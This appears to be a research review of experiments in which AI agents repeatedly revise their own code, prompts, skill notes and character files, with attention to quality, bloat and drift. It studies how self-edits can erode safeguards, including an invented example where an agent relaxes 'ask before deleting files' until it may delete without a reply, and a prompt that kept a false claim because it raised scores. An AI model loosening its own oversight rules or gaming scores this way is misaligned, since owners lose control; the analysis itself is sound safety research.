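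Even when revision helps, it may be a poor use of a cycle. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving code written by language models, then reran ten techniques with the same number of model calls for each. The simplest alternative was to have the model write several new versions and let a program pick the best. This matched or beat self-refinement and four other approaches in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures the program hadn't used to choose. Of 66 prominent techniques, only one beat it by more than chance would explain on the quality the technique was meant to improve, and with 66 techniques tested, that result may also be due to chance.

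Kadam also found some harm to correct code. On the two models that did best at the first attempt, almost every technique lowered the score on an older programming test. But on problems from contests held after the models' training ended, no technique clearly raised or lowered correctness. The loss on the older test may therefore have more to do with the test, which the models had probably seen in training, than with revision.

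### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

Two rounds are few compared with a loop that runs every day. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models produce an answer and then revise it 11 times in response to vague requests such as "make it better". They used 50 problems each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas.

The code grew much longer. The table gives its line count under the "make it better" request as a multiple of the first version's.

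| Model | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 5 | Version 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.9 | 15.4 | 24.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

Agents in SlopCodeBench also wrote longer and longer programs, but unlike these models, they had new specifications to meet. More specific requests led to less growth. Claude's code ended up 14 times as long when Claude was asked to make it faster and about ten times as long when asked to make it more readable.

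Claude and GPT-OSS-20B passed the most tests with their first versions of the code, and in one condition Claude passed 90%. Their pass rates then fell quickly, often to nearly zero by the fourth version.

This result is hard to interpret as evidence against forced revision because, in each round, the model saw only its previous output and the request to improve it, without the original problem or any test results. The problems asked for short pieces of data-analysis code that had to fit a particular setting, and a model that no longer knows the setting can easily write code that doesn't fit. Much of the collapse could therefore come from the missing specification rather than the order to keep improving.

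The output limit may also have contributed. Javaji and colleagues capped each answer at 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Claude's code stopped growing after about the fifth version, as it would if many answers were hitting the cap, and a program cut off in the middle usually won't run.

Working without the original specification is still a realistic hazard for an agent that edits its instructions by reading only the latest version. An operator can prevent this by showing the agent the specification in every cycle. Javaji and colleagues didn't run a version in which the models could see the problem throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how much this would help.

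In one coding run, Llama had to write a program that drew a set of charts and labeled only the even numbers on the axis. Its first version passed the test, so no revision was needed. The next versions prepared the labels in advance, stored them for reuse and trimmed the loop that applied them. The fifth version failed because the test called a function that no longer existed, and the sixth failed because of an unclosed quotation mark. The other ten passed. Over the 12 versions, a model acting as judge lowered the code's score for readability from 8 out of 10 to 2, and its score for how well it suited the size of the problem from 7 to 1.

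Repeated revision can also make code less safe. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that, in sequences of ten revisions, 27% of the rounds that specifically requested better security made the code safer on balance, mostly among the first three. Later rounds introduced subtler flaws that often outweighed these gains, although the code looked more sophisticated each time. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which describes 96 sequences of revisions by GPT-4o, the rate of security degradation was still 28.6% when the prompt explicitly asked for stronger security. One cause was that the model removed input checks while pursuing other goals, such as speed.

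In mathematics, by contrast, scores rose. Javaji and colleagues chose very hard problems, and Claude's share of correct answers rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the 12 versions. Llama's rose from 6.9% to 40.5%, and to about 82% when the request was to explain each step in more detail. These gains call for some caution because a language model graded the answers, and it gave Llama's final reasoning an average of only 3.7 out of 10. But a rise is consistent with how review works, since models that start with mostly wrong answers have few correct ones to spoil.

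Even in mathematics, further revision could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On one problem, Claude first answered 15, then gave the correct answer of 14 in versions three to six. It returned to 15 in version seven and kept that answer to the end. A loop that always replaces the current answer with the newest one would have ended with the wrong answer, and so would a loop with a gate that couldn't identify the correct one.

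### Ten rounds of revising an abstract

A more recent model behaved very differently on a task that always gave it the information it needed. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing while preserving every claim and number.

They measured each revision by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to get from one version to the next, then dividing by the length of the longer version. The average revision shrank quickly and closely followed this formula, in which t is 0 for the first revision, 1 for the second, and so on:

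share of text changed = 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first part shrinks by about 60% with each revision. The second part, 0.0070, is a floor below which the edits don't fall. For an abstract of 1,500 characters, the formula gives:

| Revision | Share of text changed | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 98 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 45 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 24 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 16 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 13 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 11 |

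If the formula continued to hold, the shrinking part would add up to only about 146 characters, however long the loop ran. The floor adds about 10.5 characters per revision, so it would match that total after 14 revisions and reach seven times as much after 100. Nearly all the editing in a long loop would then be residual tinkering. (Wu and colleagues fitted the formula to ten revisions, so this stretches it a long way.)

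Those figures are for the default setting, at which the model chooses words with some randomness. Wu and colleagues also ran it at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. They say a text has reached an exact fixed point when the model returns it without changing any characters. All 50 abstracts reached this point at temperature 0, after an average of 2.6 revisions, and 94% reached it at the default setting, after an average of 4.7.

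A fixed point isn't necessarily permanent, though. At the default setting, the model left only 56% of the abstracts unchanged in the tenth revision. It had left another 38% unchanged in an earlier revision but later began editing them again.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first revised and final versions of ten abstracts, and preferred the final version every time. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The judge gave all ten final versions full marks for clarity, conciseness, style and accuracy, so its scores do not distinguish between them, and models may prefer the way models write. The ten abstracts came from the temperature 0 runs, in which most texts had settled by about the third revision. The result therefore supports a few rounds of revision but provides almost no evidence about later rounds.

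The instructions probably account for part of the difference from the coding experiment. Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to revise only where it could make a genuine improvement, to keep sentences that were already as good as possible, and to avoid needless rewording, so it could leave any sentence unchanged. They didn't test a prompt without these instructions, so we can't tell how much of the settling was due to this permission, the model or the type of text. As a simple stopping rule, they suggest ending the loop once two revisions in a row make almost no difference.

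### What a quota would do to a settled text

At the default setting, the final revision left 28 of the 50 abstracts unchanged. A quota on adopted changes would have required the model to alter those abstracts too. None of these experiments imposed such a quota on a settled text, but one study of rewording comes close.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each paraphrase had to change the wording but keep the meaning. Although many wordings were possible, the text usually fell into a cycle of two, in which each version closely resembled the one before last. When paraphrasing a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, for example, GPT-4o mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round seven, a "protection" in round eight and a "safeguard" again in round nine.

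This churn was hard to prevent. The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four prompts or four models, and when they made word choice more random. When they required each version to differ from both of the previous two, the text fell into a cycle of three versions.

Requiring an agent to make a change that it hasn't made recently might therefore only lengthen the cycle. It would also make the churn harder to spot, because a log that compares each version only with the last one would show plenty of change every time. Comparing each version with those two and three back would show that the text kept returning to earlier versions.

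Wang and colleagues found similar cycles when they asked models to polish paragraphs. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a comparable task, but its texts mostly stopped changing. Permission to leave good sentences alone is a plausible reason for the difference, but the models and texts also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The periodicity score that Wang and colleagues used can't by itself distinguish a text that cycles from one that has stopped changing, because it measures how closely a text resembles the version from two rounds earlier, and an unchanged text matches that version perfectly. The better evidence for cycles is that neighbouring versions differed more than versions two rounds apart.

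An agent that alternated between two good wordings would waste computing time and fill the log, but it would keep working about as well as before. An agent that edits its own harness can also make riskier changes. It can add a rule or a procedure, as the models did when they made working code 40 times longer, or look for a neighbouring problem to fix, which accounted for most of the unnecessary edits in FixedBench. If its instructions also forbid cosmetic edits, in the hope that every change will be useful, only these riskier changes are left to meet the quota.

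## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own instructions and code

An agent that damages its own harness has to make its next edit with the damaged harness, whereas a model that revises an abstract badly is just as capable when it starts the next one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment with agents that edit their own harness. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) instead tests each change on programming tasks, and it keeps old versions in case the new ones are worse.

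### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The DGM started from one simple coding agent with two tools, one that ran commands and one that could view or overwrite a file but not edit part of it. For the main test, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model's weights never changed, so any improvement had to come from the harness.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, which holds every working version so far. The program gives each version a weight that depends on s, the share of tasks it solves, and c, the number of working children it already has:

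weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

The chance of selection is proportional to this weight. A version that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth of them has a weight of 0.047. Once the stronger version has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the program is about equally likely to pick either.

The program then usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of the failure and proposes one improvement, which must apply beyond that task. The prompt gives o1 no option to leave the agent unchanged. The parent then edits its own code to implement the proposal, which produces the child.

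Finally, the child attempts ten tasks. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. More promising children attempt 60 tasks, and the best attempt 200.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained tools for viewing a range of lines and replacing a piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

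Much of the gain on SWE-bench was probably real. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same harnesses on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the original 19.0%. The agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the original's score, although it had never trained on those exercises. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well, beating the original on Polyglot by only about one point with two other models.

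### When every working version replaces the last

The Darwin Gödel Machine must attempt an edit to its own code in every iteration, so it works under a quota on proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues also ran it without an archive of earlier versions. In that run, each new version replaced its parent if it could still edit code, however badly it scored, which is close to a quota on adopted changes. About a third of the new versions met this condition, so about 26 changes took effect in 80 iterations.

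| Version that the program edits next | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest that works | 23.0% | 14.0% |

(The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 exercises, on which the original agent scored 14.0%.)

One run always edited the best version so far, which amounts to a quota on proposals only, because a worse version never replaced the best one. That run reached 39.7% on SWE-bench. When each new version had to replace the previous one, the score started at 20.0% and never passed 23.3%, and there was no gain on Polyglot.

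The full archive did even better. It let the DGM build on versions that had scored below their parents, as it did twice in the line leading to the best SWE-bench agent. This supports exploration, but not compulsory replacement.

### Selection among edits that don't help on average

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the DGM's public logs to test whether its edits fixed the failures that prompted them. The program picks the failed task at random, so if the choice of task made no difference to the edit, the child should solve that task no more often than the parent's other failed tasks.

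Across 145 edits from six runs, the child solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with the 16.4 expected by chance. The success rate was 8.3% for the chosen tasks and 11.6% for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points. In one run, o1 proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines in response to three different failures, which may well be a good idea but doesn't diagnose any particular failure.

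The edits also broke nearly as many tasks as they repaired. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. In the run with compulsory replacement, the average change was +0.1 points.

To see how such edits could take an agent from 20% to 50%, He simulated each run 2,000 times, assuming that edits had no effect on average. For the main run, the edits' true effects had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, an estimate that excludes test noise. The best score in a simulated run was typically 51%, and it was between 37% and 65% in nine runs out of ten.

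The simulated scores rise because the archive keeps the good edits and the program builds on them more often. If a loop could measure every edit perfectly and reject the harmful ones, the earlier formula for expected gain would give 0.4 × 6.4, or about 2.6 points per edit. Twelve edits at that rate would add about 30 points, as much as the DGM gained. About half of the DGM's 80 attempts produced a working agent.

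The simulation shows that selection would be enough to produce the rise, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Its values for the size of the effects, the test noise and the share of child agents that worked also came from the runs it was meant to explain.

For the run with compulsory replacement, the simulated best score was typically 24%, close to the real 23.3%. This match is partly built in, because the simulation gave those edits no real effect and attributed all the variation to noise. But the real score barely moved, whereas 26 unselected edits whose true effects had a standard deviation of 6.4 points would typically have moved it by about 33 points (√26 × 6.4). The edits in this run must therefore have had smaller effects than those in the main run. Compulsory replacement may have kept the agent too weak to make edits with larger effects, but one run isn't enough to establish that.

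Each SWE-bench score in the table comes from a single run, and a run of the DGM took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. In the simulated runs, chance often produced a gap as large as the one between 39.7% and 50.0%, so it is uncertain whether keeping an archive works better than always editing the best version. The result for compulsory replacement is harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeat runs of the alternatives.

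Current models are also much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may produce a higher share of good edits. But an agent that fails 80% of its tasks has plenty to fix. The main run suggests that edits may help less once there is less to fix, since the average benefit of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

### Rewriting instructions that already work

He's own experiments come closer to the case of an agent with little to fix. In the first study, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of instructions. The sound version told it to think carefully but briefly, and to finish with a line beginning "Answer:". The model got 79.4% right with this version and 53.3% right with another that added three bad rules, including one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten and one to write counts in words.

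The same model then had to write improved instructions. It received either one question it had failed, with the correct answer, or only the category of questions on which it was weak, or no evidence at all. Each rewrite took effect without having to pass a check first. The table gives the average change in score, with the number of rewrites in brackets.

| Evidence | Sound instructions | Instructions with bad rules |
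|---|---|---|
| One failed question | −19.0 points (27) | +5.4 points (28) |
| The name of a weak category | −38.4 points (6) | −1.2 points (6) |
| None | −35.4 points (3) | −12.4 points (4) |

The figures for rewriting without evidence are rough because they come from so few rewrites. The loss of 19.0 points is much more reliable. Only 4 of those 27 rewrites improved the score.

When the model rewrote its instructions after seeing one failed question, it then solved that question in 52% of cases, compared with 27% for the other questions it had previously failed. But the average rewrite of the sound instructions corrected about 10 of 37 wrong answers and spoiled about 44 of 143 right ones. An agent that checked only the question it had seen would have counted many of these rewrites as successes.

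The instructions with bad rules improved because a single rule caused many failures, so one good edit could fix them all. Even then, the model often misdiagnosed the fault. In 12 cases, it saw a failure in which it had answered "five" instead of the expected "5" because a rule told it to write counts in words. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the problem. In six cases, the model concluded that it hadn't followed the rule, and two rewrites made the rule stricter.

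### How much of the loss came from format

In the 1,201 cases He examined, a rewrite of the sound instructions had spoiled a right answer. The model gave a different answer in 42% of these cases. The other 58% were failures of form. In 30% of the cases, the model reached the 512-token limit before it answered, and in the remaining 28% it gave the answer in the wrong format or left out the answer line.

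Most of these problems go back to one line in the instructions, which set the length of the reasoning and the format of the answer. The rewrites that kept this line lost 4.9 points on average, and those that changed it lost 26.0. (The model chose whether to keep the line, so other differences between the rewrites may have contributed.)

When He accepted other formats and raised the length limit for answers that had been cut off, the loss shrank from 19.0 points to 9.8, so strict scoring accounts for about half of it. That half could still matter outside a test, because a program written to read one format may fail when it receives another.

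In a second study, the harness added the rules about length and format, so the model couldn't edit them. Qwen's rewrites of the sound instructions now lowered the score by 0.2 to 1.0 points on 240 held-out questions. Protecting those rules probably accounts for much of the difference from the first study, but the studies also used different questions, a different layout for the instructions and different numerical precision. Rewriting instructions that contained a planted error raised the score by 2.2 to 4.4 points.

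The second study also tested cosmetic edits by making ten copies of each set of instructions that differed only in their spaces and line breaks. This changed the net score by between −0.4 and +1.7 points for Qwen, and by between −1.7 and +4.2 points for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. A gate that tested each version only once could therefore accept a change in spacing as a four-point improvement.

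### Copies in place of repairs

Another agent in the second study answered questions about an online shop by writing short Python programs. The programs called a small library of helper functions, which the agent could edit. One copy of the library had three planted bugs, such as a function that read only the first page of a customer's orders. The other copy had no planted bugs, but the agent using it still made systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents.

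When the model had to rewrite everything it was allowed to edit, 186 of its 357 working rewrites were exact copies of the existing agent. As in comma selection, the copies preserved what already worked, and the rewrites made only about 0.3% of right answers wrong.

Copying was usually wrong here, though, because every request included a question the agent had failed, so there was always something to fix. When He's program told the model which function or piece of guidance to change, edits made after seeing the failure raised the held-out score by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 for whole rewrites. These targeted edits also spoiled about 5% of right answers. The program found the right place to edit using a correct version of the library, which a real agent wouldn't have. Even the agent without planted bugs gained 9.8 points this way, so the lack of a known bug is weak evidence that nothing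 needs fixing.

Edits to code may also be more likely to help than edits to prose. *Agentic Harness Engineering* describes a coding agent whose harness another agent improved over many rounds. The new tools, memory and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools) each raised the score when used alone, but the new system prompt lowered it.

### Eight rounds with a gate

To test whether small differences add up, He ran eight-step loops with Qwen on the reasoning questions. At each step, the model was given a random failure and rewrote either all the instructions or one section. The new version replaced the old one if it scored at least as well on a separate set of 180 questions. For comparison, GEPA, an established program for improving prompts, was run with the same budget.

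| Method | Sound instructions | Instructions with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | +0.4 points | +14.5 points |
| Rewrite one section | +0.6 points | +13.3 points |
| GEPA | −0.3 points | +14.4 points |

All three methods found and removed the planted error, a rule about rounding, but none meaningfully improved the sound instructions. The loops adopted 43% of the full rewrites and 38% of the single-section edits. On the sound instructions, these changes mostly altered the wording without improving results, because the gate accepted revisions that scored the same as the current version.

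The experiment didn't include an eight-step loop without a gate, so it can't show how much harm the gate prevented. The models are also small, with about four billion weights each, and a stronger model might find improvements they missed.

### Does a gate make a difference?

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, compared loops with and without a gate. In each run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went through ten rounds of answering three questions, receiving feedback and rewriting its own prompt. In the ungated loops, every rewrite took effect. In the gated loops, the model wrote three candidates each round, and the best replaced the current prompt only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. The tests covered expert science questions, arithmetic with invented symbols, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling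 the truth.

In 24 comparisons, the gate brought no significant improvement. But Melcer and colleagues ran each gated loop only five times, so most of these comparisons had only an 18% chance of detecting even a large benefit.

They therefore ran a bigger test on Web of Lies, in a set-up where the gate had clearly helped. The gate beat the ungated loop when it had five candidates per step but not when it had only one, although the test had a good chance of detecting a large difference. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having more candidates to choose from, and little from being able to reject a bad one.

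This is evidence that compulsory adoption is not always harmful, but the conditions favoured it. The runs began with prompts as short as "Answer the given multiple choice question", so a bad rewrite could do little damage. The gate was also noisy because it relied on only 50 questions.

The same experiments contain weak evidence that compulsory adoption can be harmful. In some runs, the model had to improve the prompt without seeing any questions or results. This worked on the science questions and the arithmetic. On Web of Lies, the test for an improvement gave p = 0.9995 without a gate, as a clear decline would, and p = 0.41 with a gate, which shows no sign of a decline. A direct comparison of the two was inconclusive (p = 0.06). When the model only had to rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning, accuracy didn't improve on any test.

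### Improvement from wrong feedback

Melcer and colleagues also marked the model's work against deliberately wrong answers. They expected this to ruin the prompts if the model was learning from its mistakes, but it caused no significant loss. They attribute this to the rewrites mostly adding general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short. This fits the finding that the DGM's edits didn't favour the failures that prompted them, so an agent can improve after reading its error log without having understood the errors.

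One of the most successful prompts contained a false statement. In Web of Lies, the right answer is sometimes "unknown", but Claude gave that answer too often. In one run, a second model acting as critic incorrectly wrote that a puzzle had a definite solution. The new prompt then included the claim that these puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", and the score rose. This instruction will produce a wrong answer whenever the right answer is "unknown". A gate based only on the score would still keep it, so specification drift can begin with a change that passes its test.

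Feedback from successes may be worse than wrong feedback about failures. In *STEVE* (2026), one round of revision based on a prompt's failures raised its accuracy considerably, while a round based on its successes lowered it sharply. A long series of revisions based only on hard cases eventually lowered accuracy too. Under a quota, an agent with no recent failures has only successes to work from.

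### Skills written on demand

A quota can also require an agent to add to its notes. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill documents help agents with 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and cybersecurity. In one condition, the agent had to write at least one skill document for a task before attempting it in a fresh session. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

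| Agent and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents did worse with their own documents than with none. Li and colleagues read through 12 of the runs to find out why. With Claude Code, writing the document sometimes used up the attempt before the agent had solved the task. In other cases, the agent trusted a mistake in its notes. One document said that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the agent followed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The benchmark's developers later changed the checker to accept the reading in millimetres as well, so this example is weaker than it looks.)

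In most of the Codex and Gemini runs examined, the agent never opened the documents. Unopened documents can't mislead an agent, so part of the deficit for those two agents remains unexplained. Even so, the documents brought no benefit to justify the work of writing them.

The agents wrote these documents before they had any experience of the task and never revised them. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that skills written this way also usually fail to help with investment tasks, but noted that they might do better if an agent could test and correct them over time. *Skill∞* (2026) supports this with results from SkillsBench, where an agent solved 45.5% of tasks with no skills, 42.9% with skills it had written in one go, 56.4% with skills prepared by people, and 60.7% with skills that had been repeatedly optimized. Repeated revision can work when each round brings new evidence.

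### How fast skill documents grow

Even useful revisions make agents' skill documents longer. In *SkillZip*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured these documents as agents revised them with two systems, SkillOpt and Memento-Skills. After five rounds, the documents were 5.6 times their original length for web searches, 3.1 times for mathematics and 6.7 times for spreadsheets, with an average of about 5.2. SkillOpt already tested each edit before accepting it, so testing for performance alone doesn't stop the growth.

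Growth at that pace would be about 39% per round, but it doesn't always continue. In a 16-round run on mathematics problems, the documents ended at 2.5 to 3.7 times their original length, depending on the model.

The longer documents beat the original, human-written ones in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and the average score rose from 0.525 to 0.570. But much of the text was repetition. Agents restated the same rule in several places or, after each failure, copied a procedure with small changes. Bai and colleagues built a program, SkillZip, that merges such repetitions without running any tests. It removed 31% of the text on average, and the score afterwards was 0.577. That difference is too small to matter, so the removed text evidently wasn't needed.

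Very long documents may also be less useful. In SkillsBench, the longest ones raised the success rate by only 0.7 points, while shorter ones raised it by 14.5 to 21.5 points. But only five tasks had documents in the longest group, and those tasks may have been unusual in other ways.

Merging repetitions after every round worked better than leaving them to accumulate. In the 16-round runs, documents that SkillZip compressed from the start ended at 1.6 to 1.9 times their original length, with about the same accuracy as the uncompressed ones. With the model Kimi K2.6, the document ended at 2.6 times its original length when compression began in round eight, compared with 1.9 times when it began in round one.

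Cutting too much text can reduce accuracy. In *SkillZip Pro*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) shortened a set of documents that a company used for content moderation. Removing 38% of the text did no measurable harm. A more aggressive version, which had no safeguards for essential rules, removed 71%, and accuracy fell by up to 26 points. If a quota counted deletions as improvements, they would need to be tested before being accepted as much as additions would.

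## How an agent's stated values and character shift when it rewrites them

When a skill document gets worse, the agent usually solves fewer tasks, and a good gate can catch the decline. Many agents also have a text describing how they should behave, but no task score directly measures whether that text has got worse. On OpenClaw, the platform for which EvoMap wrote an early Evolver skill, this text is a file called SOUL.md. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), it holds the agent's persona, tone and behavioural boundaries, while a separate file holds operating instructions.

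OpenClaw agents can edit their own SOUL.md, and they reread it at every "heartbeat", a periodic check-in, according to *Autoreflection* (2026). In the experiments for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), none of the 13 agents was allowed to edit its own SOUL.md, as a precaution against personality drift that another researcher had documented.

A fault in code often causes a crash or a failed test. Some damage to prose is also easy to detect: when He's rewrites changed the line that set the answer format, scores fell. But if an agent deletes "admit when you are unsure" from its character file, nothing crashes, and its scores may even rise if the test rewards confident answers. A designer can write tests for such a line only by thinking of the situations where it matters, and many of those are rare.

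The review is also less reliable than testing a program, where the results don't depend on who wrote the code. When an agent assesses a new description of its character, the current one influences its judgment. If the last edit added an instruction to be decisive, the agent is more likely to see a cautious rule as a defect in the next review. Each edit can therefore change the standard for judging the next one.

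### Four reasonable edits

In this invented example, an agent's owner writes one rule about deleting files, and the agent revises it once a week.

| Week | Reason for the edit | Rule after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Ask before deleting files. |
| 1 | The agent had asked 30 times about temporary files it had made itself | Ask before deleting files, except temporary ones. |
| 2 | The disk had filled up with duplicates and outdated copies | Ask before deleting files, except those no longer needed. |
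| 3 | The owner had complained about answering the same question 12 times in one job | Ask once per job before deleting files, except those no longer needed. |
| 4 | A job had stalled overnight while the owner slept | Ask once per job before deleting files, except those no longer needed. If nobody replies within ten minutes, go ahead. |

Each edit solved a real problem, and all four would have passed a check that counted finished jobs. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would have seen only small changes. But the agent is now allowed to delete a folder of family photographs at 3 a.m. because it judges them unneeded or because its owner is asleep, a rule the owner would have rejected in week 0.

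Here the text changed, the behaviour changed, and the owner would object to the result, but these three don't always occur together. Replacing "ask" with "check with the owner" changes only the text. An agent that gets careless during a long session behaves differently even though its text is the same. The exemption for temporary files changes both text and behaviour, but the owner may welcome it. So neither a count of edits nor a measured change in behaviour is enough to establish specification drift.

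### Agents that may revise their own character

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they lose water every turn and die when it runs out. The characters range from a medic to a poisoner. Each starts with two identical profiles of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One stays fixed, and the agent may edit the other, called its current profile.

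Each agent scores its own memories for importance from 1 to 10. When the scores of its new memories add up to a set threshold, it reflects by reviewing both profiles and its most important memories, then deciding whether to revise the current profile. It is never required to make a revision, and its instructions discourage one by stating that "most reflections change nothing, and that is the expected outcome".

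The main pilot had nine runs of up to 300 turns, with three levels of water loss. The agents added 111 moral boundaries in these runs, and the largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. One agent, a disgraced negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In the three runs that Ng and colleagues break down by type of character, 17 of 75 profiles changed, and no type lost more boundaries than it gained. People also tend to add things when they are asked to improve something.

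A separate test varied the threshold for reflection in three runs of 40 turns each. At a threshold of 150, one of the 25 agents revised its profile, compared with two at 80 and five at 40. More frequent review can thus lead to more revision even when agents are free to decline, though the exact numbers mean little with only one run per threshold. Many agents died or never gathered enough memories to reflect, so the total of 8 changed profiles out of 75 isn't the share of reflections that led to a change.

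The results come from one model playing the same 25 characters. Ng and colleagues identified the self-deception theme only after reading the additions, and they warn that showing an agent its old and new profiles may encourage talk of moral change. Counting boundaries can also mislead. In one run, the seven ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries, but after the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest, the net gain in boundaries that protected other people was one.

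A new boundary also doesn't show that the agent behaved differently. A water trader called Hale revised its profile five times in one run and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception". Hale completed no trades in that run, and the experiment didn't test whether the new self-description predicted its later behavior.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts from scratch. Each model drafted a version, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. There were 54 runs, most with a limit of 20 versions. Again, revision was optional.

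The instructions seem to have affected whether the models stopped. Each of the six models had three runs under each instruction. They declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 runs when given no goal, but in only 7 of 18 when told to create a better version of themselves. The two Claude models stopped every time under both instructions, so the whole difference came from the other four. Similarly, in FixedBench, telling an agent to edit the code led to more unnecessary edits.

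GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov extended another to 101 versions. The prompt stayed at roughly 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. Between versions 49 and 50, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", but the prompt kept the same eight sections. GPT-4o called this a "remarkable evolution". It discarded 4% of its drafts, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.5.

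Despite these changes, honesty, clarity and curiosity stayed in the prompts of all six models, even in the longest run, probably because each model's weights never changed and the same training shaped every version. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that edit only their harness. But Stroganov measured only what the prompts said, and a prompt can keep the word "honesty" while the sentences around it weaken the rule. In the same way, the file-deletion rule still began with "Ask" in week 4.

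### Restoring the text without restoring the behaviour

The obvious remedy for a bad revision is to restore the old text. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether this works. Tallam edited an agent's self-description, replacing instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty with instructions to be concise and decisive. The agent was neither required to revise itself nor given the chance.

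GPT-4.1 mini answered five workplace questions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's system. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average scores across the five questions.

| Condition | Favours immediate action | Thorough | Aware of uncertainty | Fits the edited description | Fits the current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
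| Original description, no memories | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the fit with the decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the original text lowered it only to 5.4. By this measure, 68% of the shift remained (3.4 of 5.0 points).

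The memories explain why, but they also make the result hard to interpret. They came from conversations in which users asked for quick, confident answers. One user said that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent with the original description might have stored and followed the same requests. Tallam didn't test this, so the experiment can't separate the lasting effect of the edit from the effect of the users' requests.

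A second pilot avoided this problem by using 50 general technical questions and answers as the memories. It covered ten tasks and 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tallam used a program to measure how much each answer differed in meaning from the one given under the original description without memories. After the original description was restored, the difference was still nearly 80% as large as before.

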